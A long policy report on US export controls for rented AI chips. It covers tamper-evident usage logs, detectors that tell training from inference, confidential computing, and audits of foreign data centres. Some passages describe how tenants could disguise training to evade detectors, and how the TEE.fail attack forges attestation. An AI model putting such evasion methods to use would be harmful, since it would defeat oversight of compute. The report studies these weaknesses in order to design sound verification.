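| Random number | 5f20…b8 |
| Hash of entry 211 | 7be1…c9 |
| Hash of this entry | d83a…f2 |

The entry contains nothing the company wrote or computed, but it casts serious doubt on the declared purpose. A thousand B200s answering shoppers would send out far more than a gigabyte of text a day. These chips are almost fully busy, but they send nearly all their data to each other.

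### How chained hashes expose later changes

The last fields protect the log against later editing. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the text gives a completely different string. In a chained log, the provider calculates each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

hash 212 = H(entry 212, hash 211)

Suppose the provider later edits entry 212 to show 300 chips instead of 1,000. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the provider recalculates that hash, entry 213 stops matching, because its own hash was calculated from the old one. Each further recalculation moves the mismatch to the next entry, up to the newest.

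A provider that holds the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash in seconds, so it has to give the newest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of chain in 1991, and in 1995 a company they had founded began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. A data centre could send its newest hash to a regulator every night, after which the provider could not alter any entry up to that night without detection. The regulator would learn nothing about the tenants, and the random number in each entry would stop it from guessing the contents and testing the guess against the hash.

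Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it. If the provider assigns 1,000 chips but records 300, the chain will preserve the 300. The chain also can't reveal an assignment that the provider never recorded.

Catching a false entry requires comparing the log with something outside it. A site with 2,000 chips has 48,000 chip-hours available each day, and the log should account for all of them, including time when chips were idle or broken. A provider that hid 700 of a tenant's chips by listing them as idle would have to explain why the site used several hundred kilowatts more than the log implied. It could invent other tenants to account for the extra power, but it would then need contracts and payments for them too. Each extra record makes the lie harder to maintain, though a determined provider could still do it.

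### What US rules ask providers to report

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American IaaS providers to report transactions with foreign customers that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had 15 days to report after learning of such a transaction. Foreign resellers would have had the same 15 days to tell their American supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

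The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the type of chip and the customer's cybersecurity practices. A provider could have estimated most of this from its allocation records. But it would have had great difficulty judging whether an unfinished model would be good at hacking, so the department planned to publish technical conditions defining which models counted.

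Under a provisional test in the 2023 order behind this duty, since revoked, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a closely networked cluster in a single data centre, and if the cluster could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 101,000 in 16-bit. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would reach it in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. So even if an American company had been the provider, one of the largest known Chinese rentals might not have been covered.

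The reporting requirements in the November 2026 rule apply to two exemptions, one for American-headquartered companies in the five listed countries and one for recommender systems. Under the first, the companies' chip suppliers must file reports monthly. To implement the rule, BIS amended parts 743 (special reports) and 762 (record-keeping) of the EAR.

Part 743 already contained an older reporting duty. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters of certain high-performance computers had to file a report after each shipment to a listed group of countries and keep the records under part 762. Such a report shows where a computer went. For rented chips, the government also needs to know who uses them, which the supplier may not know. A server maker that sells 10,000 chips to an American cloud company in Johor can report the buyer and the quantity, but the cloud company knows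 the tenants. When the cloud company ships its own servers, it is the exporter and files the report itself, so the same government office would receive reports from companies that know very different amounts about who uses the chips.

The licensing threshold gives providers more reason to keep usage logs than the monthly reports do. A provider with Chinese customers has to know how many chips each customer has at any moment and which sites to count together. If BIS later asks whether a tenant went above 12,000,000 TPP, a provider without daily allocation records will have trouble proving that the tenant did not.

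### Telling training from other work

Under the November rule, the licence for most rentals depends on where the tenant is headquartered and the number of chips, not on whether the tenant is training. The type of work does matter for the recommender exemption, checks on a tenant's stated purpose, and any future rule that covers training runs.

The readings that chips already report are the easiest evidence to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses only the physical measurements in NVML to separate training from inference (running a finished model) and other work, without slowing the chip. An earlier system, WAVE, identified different families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its 24 detailed counters added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, turning an hour's work into 13 to 54 hours. No tenant would accept that delay from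 a permanent monitor. Because the newer method relies on NVML, a tenant can still feed it false readings.

A current probe outside the chip removes that opportunity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with a coil that senses the current in a cable. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by the optimiser update, when the chip adjusts the model's weights at each step.

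The researchers then tried to evade the detector by altering training programs in four ways to make them look like inference, and made 680 more recordings. A detector trained on the other disguises, but not on the one being tested, identified training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the four. However, a tenant can choose its disguise and will naturally use the fourth.

Five seconds may also be too short for the runs that regulators care about most. DeepSeek-V3's training steps took roughly 20 seconds each, judging by the batch size and running time in DeepSeek's technical report, so most five-second recordings of that run would have contained no optimiser update. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses five-second windows, and its detection rates exclude windows that contain only part of a step. Longer windows should help, but they need testing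 on large clusters, where each chip spends part of its time waiting for thousands of others.

That work does suggest a better approach, which is to learn what the tenant's declared work looks like and flag anything that differs. A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples of training and may miss a disguise that nobody thought to include. In the experiment, the researchers trained one version of this monitor on separate recordings of the declared work, made on the same chip with the same probe, and tried it on 62 other runs. For the Singapore company, a provider would record a real shopping assistant and check whether the 1,000 chips behaved like it. The method puts a greater burden on honest tenants, who would have to declare their work in detail and update the declaration whenever they changed it. It suits a tenant that runs one service for a year much better than it suits a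 research laboratory.

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for one large run in the power draw of a whole data centre. The researchers built artificial power signals by adding together one dominant training run, several smaller ones and some fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. For comparison, they replaced the dominant run with inference and changed nothing else. The smaller runs had rhythms in the same range as the large one, which made the test harder and more realistic. A single meter is hard for tenants to tamper with and needs no access to their machines, but it can show only that someone in the building is training. That would be enough if the building had one tenant, but in a shared building the provider would still have to find out which tenant was responsible.

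*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers the case where neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. The method gives the chip known calculations and memory tasks and measures how long they take. If the chip is secretly doing something else, the answers come back late. This can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy, which would help expose the provider that listed 700 chips as idle, but it provides much less information about what the chip is doing.

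All these methods may become less useful as AI workloads change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, because models gain ability from more computing during use and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. The two already overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model generates huge numbers of answers and then learns from the good ones. Generating the answers looks like inference and can take up most of the chips' time.

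The recommender exemption is harder still, because sorting work into training, inference and non-AI doesn't distinguish recommenders from language models. Both involve training and inference.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the activity it detects is rare. A hypothetical provider has 10,000 tenants, ten of which are training large models that a rule covers. Its detector flags 95 percent of the covered tenants and 2 percent of the rest. On average, it correctly flags 9.5 tenants and wrongly flags about 200, so an investigator who picks a flagged tenant at random has less than a one in twenty chance of picking a covered one.

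A compute threshold reduces the number of tenants the provider has to screen. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 tenants rent enough chips to train a model the rule covers, and all ten covered tenants are among them. The provider then runs the same detector on only those 200.

| | All tenants | Tenants above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants checked | 10,000 | 200 |
| Covered tenants caught | 9.5 | 9.5 |
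| Innocent tenants flagged | 199.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4.5% | 71% |
| Cost at $50,000 per investigation | $10.5 million | $0.7 million |

The detector is as accurate as before, but it raises fewer false alarms because it examines far fewer innocent tenants. However, a covered tenant can avoid examination by splitting its order among several providers to stay below the threshold.

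Running the test repeatedly can bring the problem back. If the provider checks the 190 innocent tenants every week and results are independent from week to week, it will get about 198 false alarms a year. Requiring two positive weeks in a row would cut that to about four, while still catching 90 percent of covered tenants in any pair of weeks. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A tenant with unusual but innocent work will probably trigger the detector every week, and the sensible response is to investigate it once and record the explanation.

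With only 200 large tenants, the provider might do better to have a person review all of them than to screen them with a classifier. A classifier is more useful for choosing which tenants to review again when their behaviour changes.

### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the provider from accessing a tenant's data. The processor encrypts the data in its main memory, the AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. Before the tenant sends its data, the chip produces a signed statement of its firmware and security settings, called an attestation, which lets the tenant check that the protection is on.

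Confidential computing hides a tenant's code, training data and model weights from the provider, so the provider can no longer check file names or running programs to see whether a supposed shopping assistant is a training job. Nvidia's confidential mode also switches off the detailed performance counters that systems like WAVE depend on.

With confidential computing, the provider can still see how many chips the tenant has, how long it keeps them and how much electricity they use. Encryption hides the contents of network traffic but not its volume or timing. Almost every field in the sample entry would therefore be the same, and the tenant's position relative to the licensing threshold would still be clear. Confidential computing weakens checks on the type of computing a tenant does, mainly those for the recommender exemption, far more than checks on the amount.

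The same hardware could in principle help a regulator. A tenant could run an agreed measuring program inside the protected area, and the attestation would show that it was the agreed program. The program might report only the total number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, in which secure hardware would account for a chip's computing and could help prove that certain operations did not take place. FlexHEG is still in early design.

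Attestation protects poorly against anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys and showed that an attacker could pretend to run work under Nvidia's protection. A provider that wanted to deceive a regulator would have the physical access the attack requires.

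### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to dislike this logging, because a daily record of chips in use shows when a developer began a large training run, how often it broke down and when it ended. A competitor could use that record to guess the release date and perhaps the cost. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to AI developers and also compete with them, already hold these records for billing. A logging rule would make them keep the records longer and give copies to more people. Personal privacy is a smaller concern, because most of the fields describe companies and only the access log tracks individual engineers.

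Daily totals are only metadata, meaning facts about a customer's work and not its contents, but finer measurements can reveal more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on it. A detailed power recording could therefore contain a trade secret, even if nobody accessed the customer's data. If providers use such recordings at all, they should run the classifier on site, keep the result and delete the recording.

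Aggregating the data gives better protection. The government could receive each large customer's monthly peak and total chip-hours, in broad bands, instead of daily entries. It would learn that a tenant had between 1,000 and 2,000 B200s in March but not that its run crashed on the ninth. It would also lose the daily pattern that made the Singapore company's shopping assistants look implausible. That loss is acceptable if the provider keeps the daily log and has already sent the nightly hashes, because an investigator with a good reason can ask for the entries later and check that nobody has changed them.

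An independent custodian could hold the detailed logs in encrypted form and release entries only for approved requests. Banking offers a partial precedent. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained international payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Under a 2010 agreement with the European Union, the EU's police agency Europol has to approve each American request, and independent overseers can block individual searches. In 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors reported that Europol had approved all of the first requests, though they were too vague to check. A custodian of compute logs would need enough information to judge each request, and enough independence to refuse one from the government that controls the supply of chips.

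The objection is strong against a rule that would collect detailed records on every tenant and send them all to one government, but much weaker against a rule that would collect monthly totals for a few hundred companies that each rent millions of dollars' worth of chips.

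## Auditing data centres in other countries

A provider's customer files and logs can be false even when they are complete and consistent. To check them, someone has to visit the data centre and compare the records with the machines and the people who run them. Getting access is the hard part, because although BIS can stop a chip from being exported to Osaka, it can't force a data centre there to admit auditors.

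### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an American team wants to inspect the Osaka site where the Singapore company rents 1,000 of the 2,000 B200s through the Tokyo reseller.

The team first needs a right of entry. International law does not allow one state to enforce its laws on another's territory without consent, so American officials have no enforcement powers of their own in Osaka. They could rely on a condition in an export licence, a clause in the contract under which the provider bought its servers, or an agreement with the Japanese government. There is no licence condition in this case, because the Osaka provider bought its chips without a licence when nobody knew of a Chinese tenant. BIS has a better chance of gaining entry to data centres that already serve large Chinese tenants, because they need licences by 17 February 2027 and BIS could make inspection a condition of each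 one.

Inspectors should choose the site themselves, since a provider with three buildings would show them the best one. Tan suggests compliance audits when a renter passes a certain amount of compute. That makes sense for declared tenants but would miss a provider that hides its largest one. Inspectors should also visit some sites at random, and some where purchases, electricity use and declared customers don't match. Surprise visits are rarely possible abroad, because the team needs visas and usually a local official to accompany it. A provider that has been sending out nightly hashes of its log can't use the notice period to rewrite the log, but it can still move machines.

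At the site, the team counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with the server maker's shipping records. The 2,000 B200s fill about 28 racks, so two people can check all of them in a day or two. The 36,000 that ByteDance reportedly rents in Malaysia would fill 500 racks, so the team would check a sample.

Inspectors need to do more than read labels. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that three people had been indicted for a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert AI servers through Southeast Asia (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers with switched labels for inspectors to find. A stronger test uses the secret key that Nvidia builds into its recent data-centre chips. The inspector supplies a random number, and the chip signs it with the key. The signature, which an empty case can't produce, shows that a genuine chip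 with that identity is present and working.

The team then matches chips to tenants. It picks several racks, checks the provider's allocation software to see who is using them at that moment, and traces each tenant to a contract, an invoice and a bank payment. It also compares the log with the electricity bills for selected past dates. In Osaka all of these records would agree, because the reseller really does rent 1,000 chips from the provider and pays for them.

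The problem would appear only in the customer files, and the reseller in Tokyo holds the important one. The provider's contract therefore has to give auditors access to the reseller's files too. Inspectors usually read only a sample of files, but they should read every file for tenants near or above the licensing threshold, since few sites have more than a handful of such tenants.

Interviews can reveal facts missing from the documents. The most useful person to interview may be the engineer who answers support calls at night, because that engineer knows who calls when the cluster breaks down, what language they speak and what they were trying to run. The salesperson knows who negotiated the price. The provider's lawyer should not choose whom the inspectors meet. Inspectors should interview staff separately, although local employment law may give staff a right to have someone present.

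Finally, the team gives its findings to the provider, which has a fixed time to respond. The provider should correct any missing signatures and suspend any tenant that can't explain its funding until it does. If the records are false, the team refers the case for investigation and returns to inspect the provider's other sites.

### Who should do the auditing

Self-auditing is the cheapest option, and providers already have access to everything they would need to check. But a provider that has filled its building for one Chinese tenant won't look hard for violations that could lose it that tenant. BIS has nevertheless relied mostly on self-reporting. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper on rules that BIS announced in January 2025, Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked how BIS could detect false statements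 by a chip's final recipient if it kept no records of its own. They also noted that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on.

A private firm can do these audits for a fee, and there are precedents for outside review. BIS's January 2026 policy on chips for China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires a qualified outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. In December 2024 a Senate committee recommended periodic outside reviews of chip companies' export-control plans, according to Newsday. But a laboratory measuring a chip has a much easier job than an auditor judging whether a customer is honest, and an auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Enron's accountants, for example, approved its books until shortly before it collapsed in 2001.

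The host government is the only auditor with a right to enter the building. It knows the local companies and speaks the language. But it may have spent years trying to attract the data centre, and it needs a law that covers rented compute. Japan's export law probably does not, so Japanese officials might have no power to demand the tenant files even if they wanted to help.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Cost |
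|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | None | Complete, at any time | Lowest, and the provider pays |
| Private firm | Depends on who hires it | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, and usually the provider pays |
| Host government | Separate from the provider, but often keen to keep the investment | By right, if local law covers rentals | The host's taxpayers pay |
| Exporting government | Separate from the provider, with interests of its own | Only by consent | Highest for each visit |

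The best arrangement is probably for BIS to choose a private firm from an approved list, the provider to pay into a common fund, and an official from the host country to attend the audit. BIS staff would then repeat a few audits to check the firms' work. This would cost the government little and stop the provider from picking a lenient firm, but it would still need the host country's agreement.

### How many sites to inspect

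If 5 percent of sites break the rules, a random audit has a 95 percent chance of landing on an honest one. The chance that *n* audits all land on honest sites is 0.95^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one offender, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 audits

This assumes that every audit of an offending site finds the breach, but the dummy servers suggest that some audits would miss it. If audits find only half the breaches, the effective rate drops to 2.5 percent and the number of audits needed doubles.

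| Share of sites breaking the rules | Audits needed if each finds the breach | Audits needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The formula also assumes a very large number of sites. With 100 sites and five offenders, 45 audits are enough, because each honest site the inspectors rule out raises the chance that the next one they audit is an offender.

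A random sample large enough to catch one offender can still miss most of the others. Among 1,000 sites with 50 offenders, 59 random audits would find about three on average and miss 47. Random audits are good for estimating how common cheating is, and they give every provider some reason to comply. To catch particular offenders, inspectors need leads. If they can use warning signs to identify a group of sites where one in five breaks the rules, 14 visits there would find about as many offenders as 59 random audits. A sensible programme would base most visits on leads but keep perhaps a quarter random, since providers would otherwise learn which warning signs to avoid.

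The same calculation applies to racks. If 5 percent of ByteDance's 500 racks in Malaysia were empty or fake, an inspector who checked about 60 at random would very probably find at least one of them.

### Consent in exchange for faster exports

BIS's 2024 Data Center Validated End User programme let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Federal Register, 2024). In return, operators had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who could also visit before approval. The programme was open to data centres in any country where the chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

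An applicant had to describe its security, its staff's access to the machines, its logging and monitoring plans, and how much compute each type of use required. It also had to list current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this. After approval, it would report to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using them, and what each customer did with its share. BIS could add conditions, such as a ban on supplying more than a set amount of computing power to countries of concern, and could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

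Besides the operator's agreement, officials would consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology, so a company that wanted the status had to get its own government to talk to the Commerce and State Departments. This is a clever way to get the host government's consent, because the request comes from a local company that wants chips rather than from the US government.

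Providers will agree to inspections only if the approval they get in return is worth having. In 2024 a provider in Malaysia could buy chips without a licence, so it had no reason to invite inspectors. BIS expected that year's rule to bring only ten applications. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme into two approvals. One let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build around the world, and the other covered specified locations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. BIS never enforced the split, and its November 2026 rule relies on licences instead, but BIS could copy the 2024 terms into those licences almost word for word. Malaysian and Singaporean providers now need licences, so many more companies would have a reason to accept inspections.

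### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023 and have wanted many of them, which gave the United States a strong bargaining position. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement worked out with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking the agreement and enforce those penalties through arbitration in London. This avoids the UAE's courts but relies on Microsoft to penalise a company it has invested in.

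In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Morgan Lewis compares with the terms the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. The governments have not published the full terms, so outsiders can't tell whether American officials may enter the data centres, how often, or what they may copy. The reporting requirements may only oblige the companies to send in their own figures.

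The Gulf states remain under a licence requirement after the November rule, which preserves the leverage for future shipments. The deals are good evidence that governments will accept conditions on data centres in their territory when they badly want the chips, but much weaker evidence about whether an audit under those conditions would find anything.

### American end-use checks in China

BIS already carries out end-use checks in China, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer is genuine or whether an exported item is where it should be. In 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters on how American officials could make these visits. The Chinese ministry arranges each visit and sends an official along, so inspectors cannot arrive unannounced.

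The two kinds of check are the pre-licence check, which establishes whether the proposed buyer is genuine, and the post-shipment verification, which looks for the goods. For a post-shipment verification, a specialist in Washington chooses a risky shipment from export and intelligence records, an export control officer visits the buyer, and the specialist recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means something is wrong, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had disappeared. A buyer rated "unfavorable" or "unverified" should be put on a watch list.

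The number of these verifications in China and Hong Kong fell to 62 in fiscal year 2022 and then rose to 238 in fiscal year 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In October 2022, a week into fiscal year 2023, BIS announced that it would penalise companies if their government blocked checks. In December it cleared about 25 Chinese companies after completing their checks and put nine Russian companies, whose government had not cooperated, on the Entity List. The threat probably contributed to the rise, but China also dropped its strict Covid rules that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

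By fiscal year 2024 the number of checks had fallen to 174, or about one for every 10,000 of the nearly 1.8 million exports. Most of those exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection, so the low ratio is less troubling than how BIS handled the checks it had chosen. Of 642 verifications from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open long after they should have been closed, and BIS had never carried out 23 of them. For 13 others, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list. BIS's management learned of the backlog from the auditors, because its computer system can't send reminders.

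The 23 missing checks covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, less than the price of one rack of Nvidia's current chips. The arrangement shows that China will admit American inspectors, at least under pressure and with an escort, but it was designed to check whether a machine is still in a factory. The same kind of visit to a data centre could confirm that every chip is in its rack, but not who is logged in.

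### How American accounting inspectors got into China

The closest precedent for overcoming a refusal comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms. China refused inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. More than 200 Chinese companies sold shares in New York with accounts that no American inspector could check. One of them, Luckin Coffee, admitted in 2020 that it had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

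In December 2020, President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company's shares could no longer trade in the United States. The PCAOB formally declared in December 2021 that China was blocking its inspections, and the two sides signed an agreement on inspections in August 2022.

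According to the PCAOB, the agreement let it choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see complete working papers with nothing removed, and interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator gave a slightly different account, saying that the PCAOB would receive the papers through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, and the ambiguity probably helped both governments sign.

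More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received full access. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which supports the case for inspections. Congress has since shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so a ban remains a threat in every later round of inspections.

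The case shows that a refusal on grounds of sovereignty can be a bargaining position. The penalty was automatic, had a deadline and fell on companies that mattered to Beijing. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. Some of the companies with the most sensitive papers thus avoided the inspections by delisting. A Chinese AI developer could similarly give up its rented chips in Malaysia and make do with domestic ones.

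China also stood to gain from the PCAOB's inspections, since they kept its companies on the American market. An audit of rented compute, by contrast, might lead to a Chinese tenant losing its chips. However, the audit would usually take place in Malaysia or Japan, where Beijing can complain and threaten but can't refuse entry.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS has few enforcement staff abroad, but the number has grown quickly. It had 11 export control officers overseas in December 2024, according to Newsday, and 12 in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and Kessler asked Congress for 65. He also wanted to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. He told the committee that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin" and that the unit should be orders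 of magnitude larger.

The request for the whole bureau was $450 million, up from $235 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq. The servers in ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster cost about ten times as much as BIS spends in a year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the money would also pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 38 engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal cases. For data centre audits, engineers may be scarcer than agents, because a former customs investigator who can spot a false invoice won't necessarily recognise a false allocation log.

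BIS carried out over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). That is about 127 for each of its 11 officers, or one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. A proper data-centre audit takes far longer. If each audit takes four people two weeks, 59 audits would take 2,360 person-days, or a year's full-time work for about 11 inspectors. With its present overseas staff, BIS could do this only by skipping nearly half of its other checks. With 65 people, the work would be quite manageable.

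More staff won't automatically mean better checks. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that BIS's posts had risen from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Its last bureau-wide planning effort was in 2016, six years before the first major controls on AI chips. A separate audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, summarised in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Report Highlights*, found weaknesses in how BIS selected risky shipments, recorded results and followed up violations. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations in that audit and with both in the audit on China.

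These are fairly mundane administrative failures, and BIS could fix them with a decent database and a supervisor who checks it. But they would ruin an audit programme for compute. Even a careful inspection in Johor is useless if nobody reads the report for two years, because the tenant could train three generations of models in that time.

### Checking location from a distance

BIS could avoid some visits by checking remotely roughly where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds must be within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is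 about 2,600 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software that estimates location from such delays.

Checking chips' locations remotely is much cheaper than sending someone to count racks, and inspectors can repeat it every day. It would help find smuggled chips. In an audit of remote access, it replaces only the chip count, because a chip in Johor that a developer in Hangzhou uses remotely is still at its recorded location.

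### When local law forbids the answers

Even when an auditor is allowed into a data centre, local law may prohibit the provider from answering questions. The best-known example is China's Data Security Law. Article 36 prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Violators face fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases and can lose their business licences.

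The article applies to data stored in China, so it does not directly protect a log kept in Osaka or Johor. But the records that would identify the Singapore company's real owner, including the private agreement about its shares, are probably in Hangzhou. The article also affects the H200s that BIS has allowed into China, because an American inspector who asks Alibaba for its list of cloud customers is requesting data stored in China on behalf of an agency with enforcement powers.

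China also has rules against foreign jurisdiction itself. Regulations that its commerce ministry issued in January 2021 cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries. A US rule that makes a Malaysian provider drop a Chinese tenant fits that description closely. The ministry can order companies not to comply with such laws, and a Chinese company harmed when someone complies anyway can sue for damages. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them, and in March 2025 the government added detailed regulations that strengthen its powers to retaliate. A provider with offices in the US and China could therefore be penalised in the US for keeping a Chinese tenant or sued in China for dropping it.

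Such laws also affect the wording of contracts. Morgan Lewis warns that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests a clause that names no country, in which each side promises to give the other accurate information it needs to comply with any laws that may apply to it. This wording allows the contract to be signed, but the parties could later dispute what the tenant promised.

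In the European Union the obstacle is narrower. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The regulation allows other ways of sending data abroad, each with conditions. Personal data means information about people, so the rule covers passports, interview notes and records of when each engineer logged in, but not the number of chips a company rents. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

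Other host countries have little-known secrecy laws. In Switzerland, anyone who performs an official act for a foreign state without permission can go to prison, and so can anyone who reveals a business secret to a foreign authority. An American inspector who interviewed staff in a Zurich data centre might commit the first offence, and the staff might commit the second.

### Ways round the conflict

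The host government can carry out the audit itself and send only its conclusions abroad. No foreign official then receives documents or asks questions on local soil, but the exporting government has to trust the conclusions. As a compromise, foreign inspectors can attend and choose the files while a local official formally requests them. China agreed to a similar arrangement for the accounting inspections.

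Redacting records works well for European privacy law because inspectors rarely need details such as an engineer's name. The provider can replace the name with a code and keep the country from which the engineer logged in. Redaction works badly when it removes the information the audit is meant to check. If Chinese law required a provider to black out the tenant's ultimate owner, the remaining pages would be useless. The PCAOB insisted on complete audit papers for a similar reason.

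A treaty is the most reliable solution, because it can change local law and meet the requirement in Article 48. The United States used international agreements on a large scale to overcome bank secrecy. Under a 2010 law, FATCA, foreign banks that do not report their American customers lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Local law barred many banks from reporting, so more than 100 governments made agreements with the United States. Under most of these, the bank reports to its own government, which passes the information on. A similar agreement on compute could require providers in Malaysia to report large tenants to a Malaysian agency and accept joint inspections. However, the network of bank agreements took years to build, and AI chips become outdated in about the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

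BIS's 2024 programme excused applicants from listing customers if a law prohibited it. That was reasonable for an application form, but the same exemption would seriously weaken an audit rule, because a provider could choose to locate in a country that prohibits disclosure. A better rule would let the provider prove that such a law applies, and then require it either to get the tenant's written consent to disclosure or to keep the tenant below the licensing threshold.

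### After a refusal or a failed audit

If a host government's inaction prevents an end-use check for 60 days after the request, BIS's policy is to put the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Suppliers must then file export information for every shipment of physical goods covered by the EAR involving the company, and they lose the usual licence exceptions. If the government still does not cooperate, BIS begins a further 60-day process to put the company on the Entity List.

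In 120 days, the Singapore company's 1,000 B200s could do about 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times what DeepSeek-V3's training took. BIS can move faster with a temporary denial order, which bars a company from taking part in American exports for up to 180 days. An audit agreement should also let BIS require the provider to suspend the tenant while a refusal lasts, so that refusing entry doesn't give the tenant time to finish a training run.

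Being put on the Entity List would hurt a data centre sooner than its owner might expect, because chips in large clusters break down frequently. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training more than a hundred times in 54 days. A listed data centre couldn't lawfully get American replacements, and American engineers couldn't help repair its other chips.

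BIS should be careful about treating every incomplete audit as evidence of guilt. The House Rules Committee amendment warns that inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists by mistake. A provider has done nothing wrong if its government refuses a visa to an American inspector, or if it obeys a secrecy law. The 60-day policy punishes the provider anyway, to push it to lobby its government. This seems to have worked in China, where the companies were influential and wanted to get off the list, but a small provider in Thailand may have nobody to lobby.

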